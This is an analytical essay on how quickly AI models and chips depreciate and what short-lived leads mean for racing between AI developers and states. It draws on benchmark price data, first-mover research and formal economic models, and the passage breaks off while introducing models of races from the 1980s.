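# How fast AI capabilities depreciate and what that means for racing

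## What it means for AI capabilities to lose value

AI systems lose value as newer ones appear, but some parts of a system lose it much faster than others. Epoch AI, a research institute, ranks AI models by general ability, and since early 2024 the typical model to reach the top has stayed there for about seven weeks. Chips seem to lose value much more slowly. Nvidia launched its A100 chip in 2020 and has released several newer generations since. Yet Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has said that Amazon is sold out of A100s and has never retired a server built on them, according to gentic.news.

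The two facts are compatible. A model takes seven weeks to lose first place, but it is still useful after that. Models and chips also compete differently. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) argue in *Evolving the Productivity Equation* that economists should count AI as a separate factor of production, partly because any number of people can use one trained model without using it up. A better model can therefore replace an older one for most customers soon after release. A better chip can't, because each chip can do only a limited amount of work and factories can make only a limited number of them. During a shortage, buyers take older chips too. The newest models even help keep old chips in use, since they need chip time for every answer.

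Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer pays for training before the model earns anything, and pays for inference with every request. It can recover the cost of training only while customers will pay more for answers than the answers cost to produce, so a short commercial life hurts the developer most when training is expensive.

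The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers pay for access. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a job, anyone with chips can sell its answers for little more than the cost of inference.

### Wear, obsolescence and relative value

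Depreciation is the fall in an asset's value over time, from any cause. The most familiar cause is physical wear, which affects chips because their components fail. Model weights don't wear out, and a copy made today is identical to the original. The nearest equivalent is that the information behind an AI system goes out of date, as Farach and colleagues point out, and they compare the resulting loss of performance to mechanical wear. A model that finished training in 2024 has no information about 2026 unless someone supplies it, though this hardly matters for a question about chemistry.

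An asset becomes obsolete when it loses value because something better or cheaper has appeared, even though it works as well as before. For example, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 a model from OpenAI's o3 family could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop by the figures in Tabarrok (2026), *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

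An old model whose weights have been saved would still get three quarters of the exam right. But nobody with a choice will pay 30 cents for an answer that costs 0.04 cents elsewhere. Anyone who says that AI capabilities depreciate should therefore specify whether they mean that the model can do less or that the price of what it does has fallen.

Relative value is what a chip or model is worth given what rivals have. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra could do as much after the release as before it, but OpenAI's position relative to Anthropic had changed.

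Obsolescence and loss of relative value are easy to confuse because they often happen together, but either can happen alone. In the o3 case, OpenAI itself released the model that undercut its old one, so the release did not weaken its position relative to any competitor. A developer's lead can grow even as all its existing models become obsolete. Conversely, if one state secretly trains a model as good as its rival's, the rival loses any military edge it had, even though customers have not seen a better product. Relative value probably matters most for racing. Prices mostly track obsolescence, so they are indirect evidence of how fast a lead disappears.

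Depreciation has a narrower meaning in company accounts, where it spreads the cost of an asset over the number of years the company expects to use it, called its useful life. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, stresses that this is each company's own estimate, not a physical property of the hardware. In early 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In the same reporting season Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years. Cooper thinks both estimates could be reasonable, since the companies may have different replacement plans. A chip can also earn money for longer than its useful life in the accounts. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029* describes reported plans by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, to keep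 A100s on the market until about nine years after their launch.

### Rates and half-lives

The simplest way to compare these speeds is to assume that value falls by the same proportion in every period. Then

V(t) = V(0)e^(−dt)

where V(0) is the value at the start, V(t) the value after t years, d the yearly rate of decline, and e the constant 2.718. The half-life is the time in which value drops by half. Setting V(t) to half of V(0) gives e^(−dt) = 1/2, and solving for t gives

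half-life = ln 2 / d, or about 0.693 / d.

For a published figure, d is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls in a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. After four quarters, about 8% of the original cost remains (0.53⁴), which is the thirteenfold yearly fall that Roodman reports. So d = ln 13 = 2.56, and the half-life is 0.27 years, a little over three months.

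Other measurements give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compiled current and historical prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's 2016 P100 chip with the recent GB300. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. If nine years separate the two chips, the price of a fixed amount of computation halved about every 21 months.

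| What got cheaper | Size of the fall | d, per year | Half-life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of AI performance | 13-fold a year | 2.56 | 3.2 months | Roodman |
| A fixed benchmark score, fast end | 10-fold a year | 2.30 | 3.6 months | *The Price of Progress* |
| A fixed benchmark score, slow end | 5-fold a year | 1.61 | 5.2 months | *The Price of Progress* |
| A fixed amount of chip performance | 37-fold in about nine years | 0.40 | 21 months | Epoch AI |

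Each half-life is the time it takes for the cost of buying the same thing new to halve. That cost limits the price an old model or chip can sell for, though the asset may hold its value better or worse than the limit suggests.

A model can lose value faster than the formula implies because its owner keeps only the margin over the cost of inference. Suppose a model's answers sell for 10 cents and cost 2 cents to produce. If competition pushes the price down thirteenfold a year, it reaches 2 cents after seven and a half months. The weights then earn nothing, though the formula still shows a fifth of the original price remaining. Cutting the old model's inference cost would only delay this.

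Chips can hold their value better than a half-life formula predicts. At a half-life of 21 months, a six-year-old chip would be worth about 9% of its original value. But *NVIDIA A100 GPU Guide 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports that an A100 still rented for an average of $1.54 an hour on one marketplace in August 2026. The formula leaves out shortages, which can hold up the price of an obsolete asset for years.

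Smooth decay is also a simplification, because prices drop in steps when someone releases a model. In striking examples, prices fall faster than average. The o3 case works out to a half-life of about eight weeks, much shorter than any in the table.

### Lead time and capability gap

Lead time is the number of months a follower needs to match a leader's current ability, and the capability gap is the difference in ability between them at one moment. People often use one as a stand-in for the other, which works only while the pace of progress stays the same.

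The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a common scale for measuring the gap. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, giving more weight to the most informative benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time.

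If progress is steady, the conversion is simple:

capability gap = speed of progress × lead time.

A lead of a given length in time now means a larger lead in capability, because the frontier is advancing faster. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year. A six-month lead therefore amounted to 3 points at the old rate and amounts to 7 at the new one. If the link between ECI scores and METR's measure still holds, which is uncertain, a leader that could once handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower's can now handle tasks about 2.6 times as long.

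The same calculation can also convert a gap in points into months. A follower 7 points behind needed fourteen months to reach the leader's old position at the earlier pace, and now needs six. When progress speeds up, a follower covers a given gap in ability sooner, but one that stays a fixed number of months behind trails by more ability. Both descriptions are accurate, but the conclusion of an argument about racing can depend on which one it starts from.

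Epoch AI has measured both the time lag and the score gap for open-weight models. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, four months should amount to less than 5 points. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recomputes the scores many times from resampled data and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months, or about 7 points, which is close to the measured gap of 8.

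Even the stricter figure may understate the lead of closed models, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks and leading laboratories don't always release their strongest models. Lead time also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model matches the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*.

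Time spent in first place is a weaker guide than either measure. GPT-5 lost the top position after 61 days even though no rival had caught up. Its replacement, GPT-5 Pro, came from the same company and scored less than half a point higher.

### Being first, holding back and racing

A first-mover advantage is a benefit of being first that lasts after others have caught up, such as keeping customers gained during the lead. Extra sales during seven weeks at the top don't qualify, because they end when the lead ends.

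Hoarding means keeping chips, models or discovered software flaws in reserve instead of using or releasing them. The arithmetic above suggests this could be expensive. If the market price of a model's abilities falls by a factor of 13 each year, a developer that shelves a finished model for six months gives up nearly three quarters of the price it could have charged. Shelving the model may still be worthwhile if its main use is to help build the next one, or if releasing it would help rivals.

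Racing means developing as fast as possible because rivals do, and spending more money or taking more safety risks than one otherwise would. A company that moves quickly because its customers will pay for better models is only competing. It starts racing when it skips tests it would have run if its rivals had been slower.

There are three views of how the speed of depreciation affects racing. The first is that short-lived leads make it less worthwhile to be first, because a lead ends before its benefits outweigh the expense and risk of hurrying. The second is that rapid obsolescence forces everyone to keep racing, because any developer that pauses will soon have nothing that customers want or rivals need to respect. The third is that even a short lead is enough to make racing worthwhile if the developer can turn it into a lasting one before it ends.

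## The view that short-lived leads make racing less worthwhile

People who hold this view compare what a developer pays to get ahead with what it earns before the others catch up. Roughly,

net gain from being first = m × L + A − c

where m is the extra profit a month that the leader makes and a close follower doesn't, L is the lead time in months, A is the value of any first-mover advantage that outlasts the lead, and c is the extra cost of hurrying, including the added risk.

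In a hypothetical race, leading is worth an extra $50 million a month to a developer, hurrying costs $400 million, and the benefits end when the lead does. The developer would have to stay ahead for eight months to break even. In reality, the best open-weight models trail the leader by only four to six months, and rival closed models are probably closer still. With a four-month lead, the developer would lose $200 million by hurrying.

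Waiting also saves money. A follower can see which of the leader's methods worked before paying to use them, and it can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. It can then spend the savings on putting AI to use, which, according to this view, matters more than having the newest model.

Racing for a short lead could still be worthwhile if the monthly profit is enormous while the lead lasts, or if the leader gains something that it keeps afterwards. Investors have argued mostly about the second possibility.

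### The fastest-depreciating asset in history

The best-known line from the commercial version of this view comes from Michael Eisenberg, a co-founder of the Israeli venture capital firm Aleph. In June 2024 he called foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, "the fastest depreciating asset in history", and the podcast 20VC used the line as the title of its episode, *Foundation Models are the Fastest Depreciating Asset in History* (2024). According to an unofficial summary with the same title (2024), Eisenberg expected most bets on such models to fail. He advised investors to look for lasting value in data, distribution and distinctive ways of working.

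In Aleph's *Gavin Baker* (2025), Eisenberg told Baker, a technology investor, that he had adopted the line after hearing Baker speak in Abu Dhabi. Baker said he had stolen it from Eric Vishria of the venture firm Benchmark and had limited it to models "without access to unique data and internet scale distribution".

That condition matters a lot because the largest developers have both. Baker meant the line as a warning to everyone else. An earlier post saved on Readwise, apparently by Baker, lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama as the only models likely to keep their value, and says even these would need renewing every 12 to 18 months. The post ranks Anthropic a step below. Anthropic is now first on Epoch AI's index, so the leaders of that time were easier to catch than the post implied. But Anthropic caught them by competing at the frontier, so its rise does little to support staying out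 of the race.

Vishria's own word for what foundation models do faster than any other asset was "commoditising", according to the page for 20VC's *Eric Vishria, General Partner @Benchmark Capital* (2024). That is slightly different from depreciating. Buyers choose a commodity on price because one supplier's product is as good as another's, but they may still use more of it every year.

By October 2025 Baker had partly changed his mind. Developers train reasoning models partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, and he thinks this training has made a large user base valuable in a new way. More users supply more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. He now expects a small group of developers that outsiders will struggle to join. If he is right, A is well above zero for that group.

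In Aleph's *The Great AI Debate* (2026), Eisenberg said that many people had been wrong to expect computing power to depreciate quickly and to doubt that inference could be profitable. Neither correction is about how long a model keeps its value. He also said that open models now compete with those of the leading laboratories, which if anything supports his original remark. Sarah Tavel, a Benchmark investor, said in the same episode that inference is profitable for many laboratories before they count the cost of training, and that the numbers look worse once they do.

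In Newcomer's *The Fastest Depreciating Asset in History, Is Also the Most Valuable?* (2026), another investor, Jeremy Levine, argues that the best AI companies could become some of the world's most valuable businesses even if their models depreciate that fast. Newspapers are a fair comparison. Publishing them was a good business for a long time, even though yesterday's paper is worth almost nothing. But the publisher had to print a new one every morning, so the comparison does little to reassure a developer that wants to slow down.

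### When being first pays

The theory behind the commercial version is much older than the technology. In the 1970s and early 1980s business schools taught that the first company into a market would keep it. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, reviewed the evidence and found three ways in which going first could pay:

- **Technological leadership.** The pioneer learns by producing, or wins a race for a patent.
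- **Scarce assets.** The pioneer gets hold of resources that later entrants also need.
- **Switching costs.** Customers would lose time or money by moving to a later entrant.

They also described four advantages of entering later. Followers free-ride on the pioneer's investments, and they enter once it is clearer which technology works and what customers want. A shift in technology can give them a new way into the market. Established firms are often slow to adapt.

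Reasoning models are a good example of the first two. By Baker's account, DeepSeek quickly followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own, and then xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did the same. OpenAI took the risk that the approach would fail, and its rivals could start out knowing that it worked.

Lieberman (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, adds network effects, which arise when customers want the product that other people use. He thinks a first-mover advantage can't be sustained without at least one of the four sources. He writes that technological leadership is hard to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog the pioneer. AI largely fits this description. The case against racing is weaker for the other three sources, since chips and experienced researchers are scarce and Baker's loop of users and data works much like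 a network effect. However, Lieberman notes that acquiring scarce resources early has seldom given a large advantage in practice.

In 2005, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla generalized the point about rapid progress by sorting markets by how fast the technology changes and how fast demand grows. Zawya (2005) carries a magazine version of their argument.

| Technology | Demand | Prospects for the first mover |
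|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Best chance of a lasting advantage |
| Slow | Fast | Lasting for a company with large resources, otherwise probably short |
| Fast | Slow | Years of losses, which only a very rich company survives |
| Fast | Fast | Highly vulnerable, though a brief gain is possible |

Hoover had the easiest conditions. It introduced its upright vacuum cleaner in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5% of households had bought one. The technology barely changed, so later entrants found it hard to offer anything different, and Hoover had time to win each new group of customers. Demand for Sony's Walkman grew very quickly, but the technology was mature, and ten years after the 1979 launch Sony still had about 48% of the market.

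Netscape, which sold the first commercial web browser, faced both fast-changing technology and fast-growing demand. It made its shareholders a great deal of money for a short time, then lost out to Microsoft. When a technology changes quickly, no single company can control it, and each change gives competitors an opening. Fast-growing demand makes things worse for the pioneer, which often can't expand quickly enough to serve all the new customers. Like the early browser market, AI clearly has both fast-changing technology and fast-growing demand.

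Later research mostly supports this, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) recounts. In a 2016 study of European mobile phone companies, Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas found that pioneers of second-generation networks had larger market shares and higher profits than their followers, but lost both advantages when the third generation arrived. Boulding and Christen found in 2003 that going first reduced long-term profits on average across industries. Golder and Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of pioneers failed, and that researchers had often mistaken surviving followers for pioneers.

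Researchers in this literature disagree about what counts as a market and who counts as first, and Lieberman doubts that some of the questions have answers. The literature is also hard to apply to AI, because most of it concerns companies that enter a new kind of market once, whereas AI developers release successive generations of the same product. Lieberman writes in his encyclopedia entry that the case for following applies most directly to fundamentally new products. When a market develops through new generations, established companies tend to play a larger part from the start. So the theory gives good reason to think that a lead in any one generation won't last, but much less reason to think that a developer can skip a generation and come back.

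Lieberman thinks large companies should probably be fast followers, letting someone else pay to create the market and then entering quickly with more resources. A small startup has little choice but to pioneer, at least in some niche.

### Spreading AI instead of inventing it

The strategic version of this view concerns states and national power rather than companies and profit. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. Many people in national security imagine a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people can. They expect the first country to reach it to win within a few years. The paper proposes thinking of the race as a "diffusion marathon" instead, in which countries compete to spread AI through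 their economies, and most of it sets out a national strategy for doing that.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case. AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, like steam power and electricity. Such a technology adds little to a country's power at first, because companies in each industry have to redesign their work around it and find people who can run it. Over several decades, the country that does this best pulls ahead, even if the original breakthrough happened elsewhere.

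Ding makes the argument at length in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, from which he adapted Ding (2024), *The Innovation Fallacy*. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarises his cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. UBS notes in its introduction to an interview with him that Britain led in steam power, but American and German dominance followed. In computing, the United States stayed ahead of Japan. Ding attributes much of the difference to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give a country large numbers of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

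If he is right, governments should focus less on being first and more on training people and helping ordinary companies adopt AI. They should also judge rivals more by their capacity to spread technology. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that China looks much weaker on this measure than on its capacity to innovate.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding suggests that AI may take ten years or more to affect national power. He describes a team of three software engineers who switched to working through AI agents. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to shift from writing code to setting up and monitoring the agents. An army or an economy would have to make the same kind of adjustment on a much larger scale. If that takes ten years, a four-month head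 start is about 3% of the process.

*AGI is not a milestone* applies the same reasoning to AGI, the supposed finish line of the race. It argues that even if everyone agreed that a system had reached AGI, the economic benefits would still depend on many complementary innovations, so the announcement would change little. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, are less dismissive of the frontier. They count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to innovate and others to use AI in the economy and national security.

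Some evidence suggests that China isn't racing to build AGI. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and aren't aiming for AGI. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise reports little public sign that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and a government's goals can change faster than its industries.

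The history is suggestive, but three industrial revolutions are a small sample. The earlier technologies could also do little to aid their own adoption, whereas an AI agent can already rewrite some of the software that a company needs in order to use it. This could shorten Ding's ten years considerably. People still need to reorganise, as the example of his three engineers suggests, though that example covers only one small team.

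### Believing in a lasting lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the idea that a race can be dangerous even if there is little to win, as long as the racers believe there is a lot. They argue that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself a serious risk to US security.

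In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Mueller explains that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, regardless of what it can really do. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it may attack first, even if no such power is possible.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a mild form of this in exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required cutting short the government's normal procedures. However, they were in a seminar, where no country was actually at risk. The exercises also can't show that the belief led participants to want aggressive action, since people who favour forceful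 responses may be more inclined to think that being first matters.

James Fearon, writing in the same collection, thinks AGI wouldn't free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To strike first and survive, the state would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons with a plan it could never test in reality, while the rival used decoys and other countermeasures. Even a state far ahead in wealth and conventional forces couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a few months' lead over such a rival gives a smaller military advantage than advocates of racing suppose. His argument doesn't apply to leads over states without nuclear weapons.

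Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Their case doesn't depend on how large the advantage is. The United States would prepare to get through the transition whoever leads, rather than try to win the race or slow progress. This seems to me the most robust of the recommendations, because better defences reduce what a rival can gain from a lead even if it lasts longer than expected.

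In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps disputes the assumption that speed is the danger. She worries more about a long period in which states must guess at each other's abilities, and thinks a faster and more open race might shorten it. Openness would be hard to achieve, since states that feel they are racing have strong reasons to hide what they can do.

### The cost of coming last

The weakest step in this view is the inference that developers have little incentive to hurry if being first brings only a small benefit. The formula at the start compares the leader with a close follower. A developer deciding whether to slow down must also compare being a close follower with being far behind, and the penalty for being far behind can be large even if the leader gains little.

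Short-lived leads make first place less attractive without making it any safer to slow down. In the invented example, the developer won't pay $400 million to be first, because a four-month lead brings in only $200 million. But suppose slowing down would leave it a year behind, and it would lose $100 million a month in profit as customers left. It would then pay the $400 million, because falling behind would cost it $1.2 billion over the year.

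The management literature contains the same warning. Suarez and Lanzolla allow that a company that waits for the pioneers to weaken may not have enough time left to master the technology. Lieberman recommends following fast and says that being a late follower is probably not a good goal. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez say in a later review, *Entry-Timing Advantages*, that researchers have moved on from studying only who was first to studying the order and spacing of companies' entry. Baker describes the big technology companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps spending because it believes that losing would be fatal.

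Also, not every developer can be a follower. If they all waited for someone else to go first, progress at the frontier would slow, and any developer that went ahead could expect a longer lead, which would make being first worthwhile again. Short leads partly result from many developers racing, so they may not last once the racing stops.

Holders of the view can reasonably reply that keeping up costs much less than leading. A fast follower doesn't pay for the leader's failed experiments and can spend the savings on testing. Open-weight models also limit how far behind anyone has to fall. A country or company that trains nothing can download a model only months behind the best closed ones, so long as developers keep releasing them. Failing to put that model to use would do more harm, and Ding's remedy for that is workforce training and adoption.

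This reply is fairly convincing for most companies and states, which use AI but don't sell it. It is less convincing for military uses in which a few months might matter, and for any country that can't get enough chips to run the models it downloads. It is least convincing for companies that sell frontier models, because a developer that falls back to the level of the best open-weight model has very little left to charge for.

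## The view that rapid obsolescence makes the race continuous

On this view, developers keep racing because no lead lasts. A developer with the best model leads only until a rival releases a better one, so it has to keep paying for new models. The faster models become obsolete, the more it must spend each year to keep its position. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

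Short leads also give followers a reason to keep racing. If the leader were ten years ahead, the followers might give up, and the leader could then slow down safely. When a lead lasts a few months, any follower with enough money has a fair chance of being first next time, so the leader can't count on anyone dropping out.

Pausing is expensive for the same reason. Open-weight models are only four to six months behind, so a frontier developer that stopped work for half a year would have little to sell that customers couldn't download.

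Someone who holds this view can accept that first place is worth little, because the view depends on how the cost of keeping any place changes as obsolescence speeds up.

### When value depends on rivals

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a formal model of this. A few developers sell access to their AI models, and each customer picks one of them. A customer is more likely to choose a model that is more capable or cheaper, but tastes also vary at random. Developer i's share of the market is then

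s_i = K_i^θ e^(−p_i) / (the sum of K^θ e^(−p) over all developers)

where K is capability, p is price and θ measures how strongly customers respond to differences in capability. Zhang and Zhang set θ at 2.5. If two developers charge the same price and one has a model 10% more capable, it gets about 27% more customers (1.1^2.5 = 1.27).

If every developer doubled its capability at unchanged prices, market shares would stay the same. A developer gains customers only by improving faster than the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, likewise assume that a rival's progress lowers a developer's profit.

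Zhang and Zhang then ask what a little more capability is worth to the developer that has it. They take this value to be proportional to θs(1−s)/K. When a rival improves, s falls, and for any developer with less than half the market the value falls too. They conclude that a developer's capability depreciates each year at the rate

d₀ + d₁g + d₂ × max(0, gap)

The first term, d₀, covers wear on servers and the upkeep of code. They set it at 8% a year.

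The second term is the pressure from the frontier. The frontier advances at a yearly rate g, which they set at 10%, and d₁ converts that advance into lost value. They define d₁ as 1 + θ(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of developers and θ is how much customers care about capability. Value therefore falls faster when there are more competitors or customers care more about capability.

The third term is an extra penalty for being behind. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the developer's, and d₂ is 0.6. The leader's gap is zero, so it has no penalty.

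With four developers, d₁ is 1 + 2.5 × 0.75 = 2.875. A leader that stops investing therefore loses value at a rate of 0.08 + 0.2875, or about 37% a year, giving a half-life of 1.9 years. For a developer half as capable as the leader, the gap is ln 2 = 0.69. The penalty adds 42 percentage points to the annual rate and shortens the half-life to less than eleven months.

The leader's depreciation rate matters most for racing. When the leader stops improving its model, the model still works as well as before and no rival is ahead yet, but it is already losing value. Rivals then pass it. After a year they are about 10% ahead, and the penalty for being behind adds another 6 points to the rate.

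Zhang and Zhang derive a minimum level of investment from this, which they call an innovation tax. The leader must spend at least (d₀ + d₁g)/M of its revenue on research, where M is the productivity of that spending. If 1% of revenue were enough to offset one point of depreciation, the leader would have to spend 37% of its revenue to stay where it was.

They also ran simulations with four equal developers. In one, a developer raised its research spending by half. The depreciation rate of the other three rose from 23% to more than 40% a year, and within five years the developer that spent more had almost the whole market. In another, the leader stopped research and its market share fell from 25% to nearly nothing in three years.

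### Checking the depreciation rate

These numbers are less reliable than the general argument. Zhang and Zhang don't derive the formula for d₁, even in their mathematical appendix, and it doesn't follow from their expression for value.

To check it, suppose that N developers have equal shares and charge equal prices that don't change. One of them freezes its capability while the others improve at the rate g. Three things then determine what happens to s(1−s)/K:

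- s falls at the rate θ(1 − 1/N)g.
- 1 − s rises at the rate θg/N.
- K stays the same.

Value therefore falls at θ(1 − 1/N)g − θg/N, which simplifies to θ(1 − 2/N)g. With four developers, that is 12.5% a year, less than half the 28.75% that the stated formula gives.

With only two developers, a little more capability is worth the most when they split the market evenly. When one stops, the rate of change in that value is therefore zero at first. Falling slightly behind hardly changes the value, even though the developer is already losing customers and profits.

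The stated formula may combine two incompatible situations. The term 1 would be correct for a developer whose capability keeps growing with the frontier, because K is in the denominator. The term θ(1 − 1/N) is the rate at which a developer loses market share if its capability stays fixed.

Zhang and Zhang report that the simulated decline of the stopped leader closely matches their theory, but the simulations use a third coefficient, 1.5, and the decline matches that rather than the 2.875 their formula gives.

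| Where d₁ comes from | d₁ | Leader's yearly rate, with wear | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated formula | 2.875 | 37% | 1.9 years |
| Simulations | 1.5 | 23% | 3.0 years |
| Value expression, capability frozen | 1.25 | 20.5% | 3.4 years |

A bigger problem is that Zhang and Zhang count obsolescence twice. Weights don't wear out, so a developer that stops should keep a model as good as before. But they subtract the whole depreciation rate from capability itself in their equation for how capability accumulates. A developer that stops therefore becomes less capable in absolute terms. This drives away customers and widens the gap, and the wider gap makes it lose capability faster.

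With the simulations' settings and equal prices, a developer whose model keeps the same capability falls from 25% of the market to about 14% in three years. If its capability also shrinks at the simulated rate, its share falls well below 1%. The sudden collapse of the stopped leader is therefore probably mostly a result of the double counting.

The innovation tax also looks too high. In the proof, the developer only has to improve as fast as the frontier. Allowing for wear, that means replacing 18% of its capability a year. On the same assumption about research productivity, the tax would then be 18% of revenue, about half the original estimate.

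Even after all these corrections, a developer that stops improving while others continue loses customers, and it loses them faster when the frontier moves faster. The true rate for AI could be higher than any in the table. If prices are equal and the frontier grows by 10% a year, the stopped developer takes three years to fall to 14% of the market, which seems slow for an industry where the typical top model keeps first place for about seven weeks.

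### Two shapes of payoff

Short leads make investment less attractive according to the first view, but more necessary in Zhang and Zhang's model. A hypothetical example shows how both can be right.

A developer has a lead L, which grows with its effort I and fades at the rate d:

dL/dt = I − dL

Effort costs cI²/2 a year, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The developer discounts future money at a rate r.

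Suppose first that its payoff is proportional to its lead, so that each unit of lead earns m a year. One extra unit earns m at first, but the unit fades at the rate d and later earnings count for less, so in total it is worth m/(r + d). The developer should increase its effort until one more unit of effort costs that much. The cost of one more unit is cI, so

best effort = m / (c(r + d)).

If m and c are 1 and r is 0.1, the best effort is 3.3 when d is 0.2 but only 0.48 when d is 2. As in the first view, the developer invests less when d is higher because what it builds soon loses its value.

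Now suppose the developer earns a fixed 3 a year while its lead is at least 1, and nothing otherwise. It starts with a lead of exactly 1. A larger lead would earn nothing extra, so it puts in just enough effort to replace what fades, which is d. As d rises from 0.2 to 2, its effort rises equally and its yearly cost rises from 0.02 to 2. Once d passes about 2.45, holding the lead costs more than it earns, and the developer quits.

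| d, per year | Half-life of the lead | Effort, proportional payoff | Effort, threshold payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 months | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 months | 0.48 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3.3 months | 0.38 | 0 (quits) |

So people who hold the first two views can agree on how fast leads disappear and still expect opposite effects on racing, because they disagree about the shape of the payoff.

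Real payoffs are probably a mix of proportional and threshold. A developer that sells to many kinds of customer may win a few more of them with each small improvement, so its payoff is roughly proportional. The payoff is closer to a threshold for a developer that sells only to customers who insist on the best coding model, or one whose model has to be clearly better than the free ones before people will pay for it. Military uses can also have thresholds, for instance if a defence either stops an attack or doesn't. The second view is more convincing for these threshold cases, but even there it predicts a continuous race only until obsolescence gets fast enough that some competitors leave.

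The proportional result also depends on *why* the lead fades. The equation has the developer losing a fixed fraction of its lead each year, which fits rivals who copy, since the more it achieves the more there is to copy. Rivals who make progress on their own reduce the lead by a fixed amount, whatever the developer has done. The equation becomes

dL/dt = I − g

and an extra unit of lead never fades. If being behind costs as much per unit as being ahead earns, that unit is worth m/r, and the best effort is m/(cr), which is 10 with the numbers above. It stays at 10 however fast the rivals move. The first view is therefore strongest where followers catch up by distillation or by imitating published methods. Where they catch up through their own research, a shorter lead gives the developer no reason to invest less.

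### Races that never finish

Economists have studied races of this kind since the 1980s. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players competing for a single prize, which goes to the first to cross a finishing line. In this model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If the rival affects the winner's effort at all, it does so only in the opening stage.

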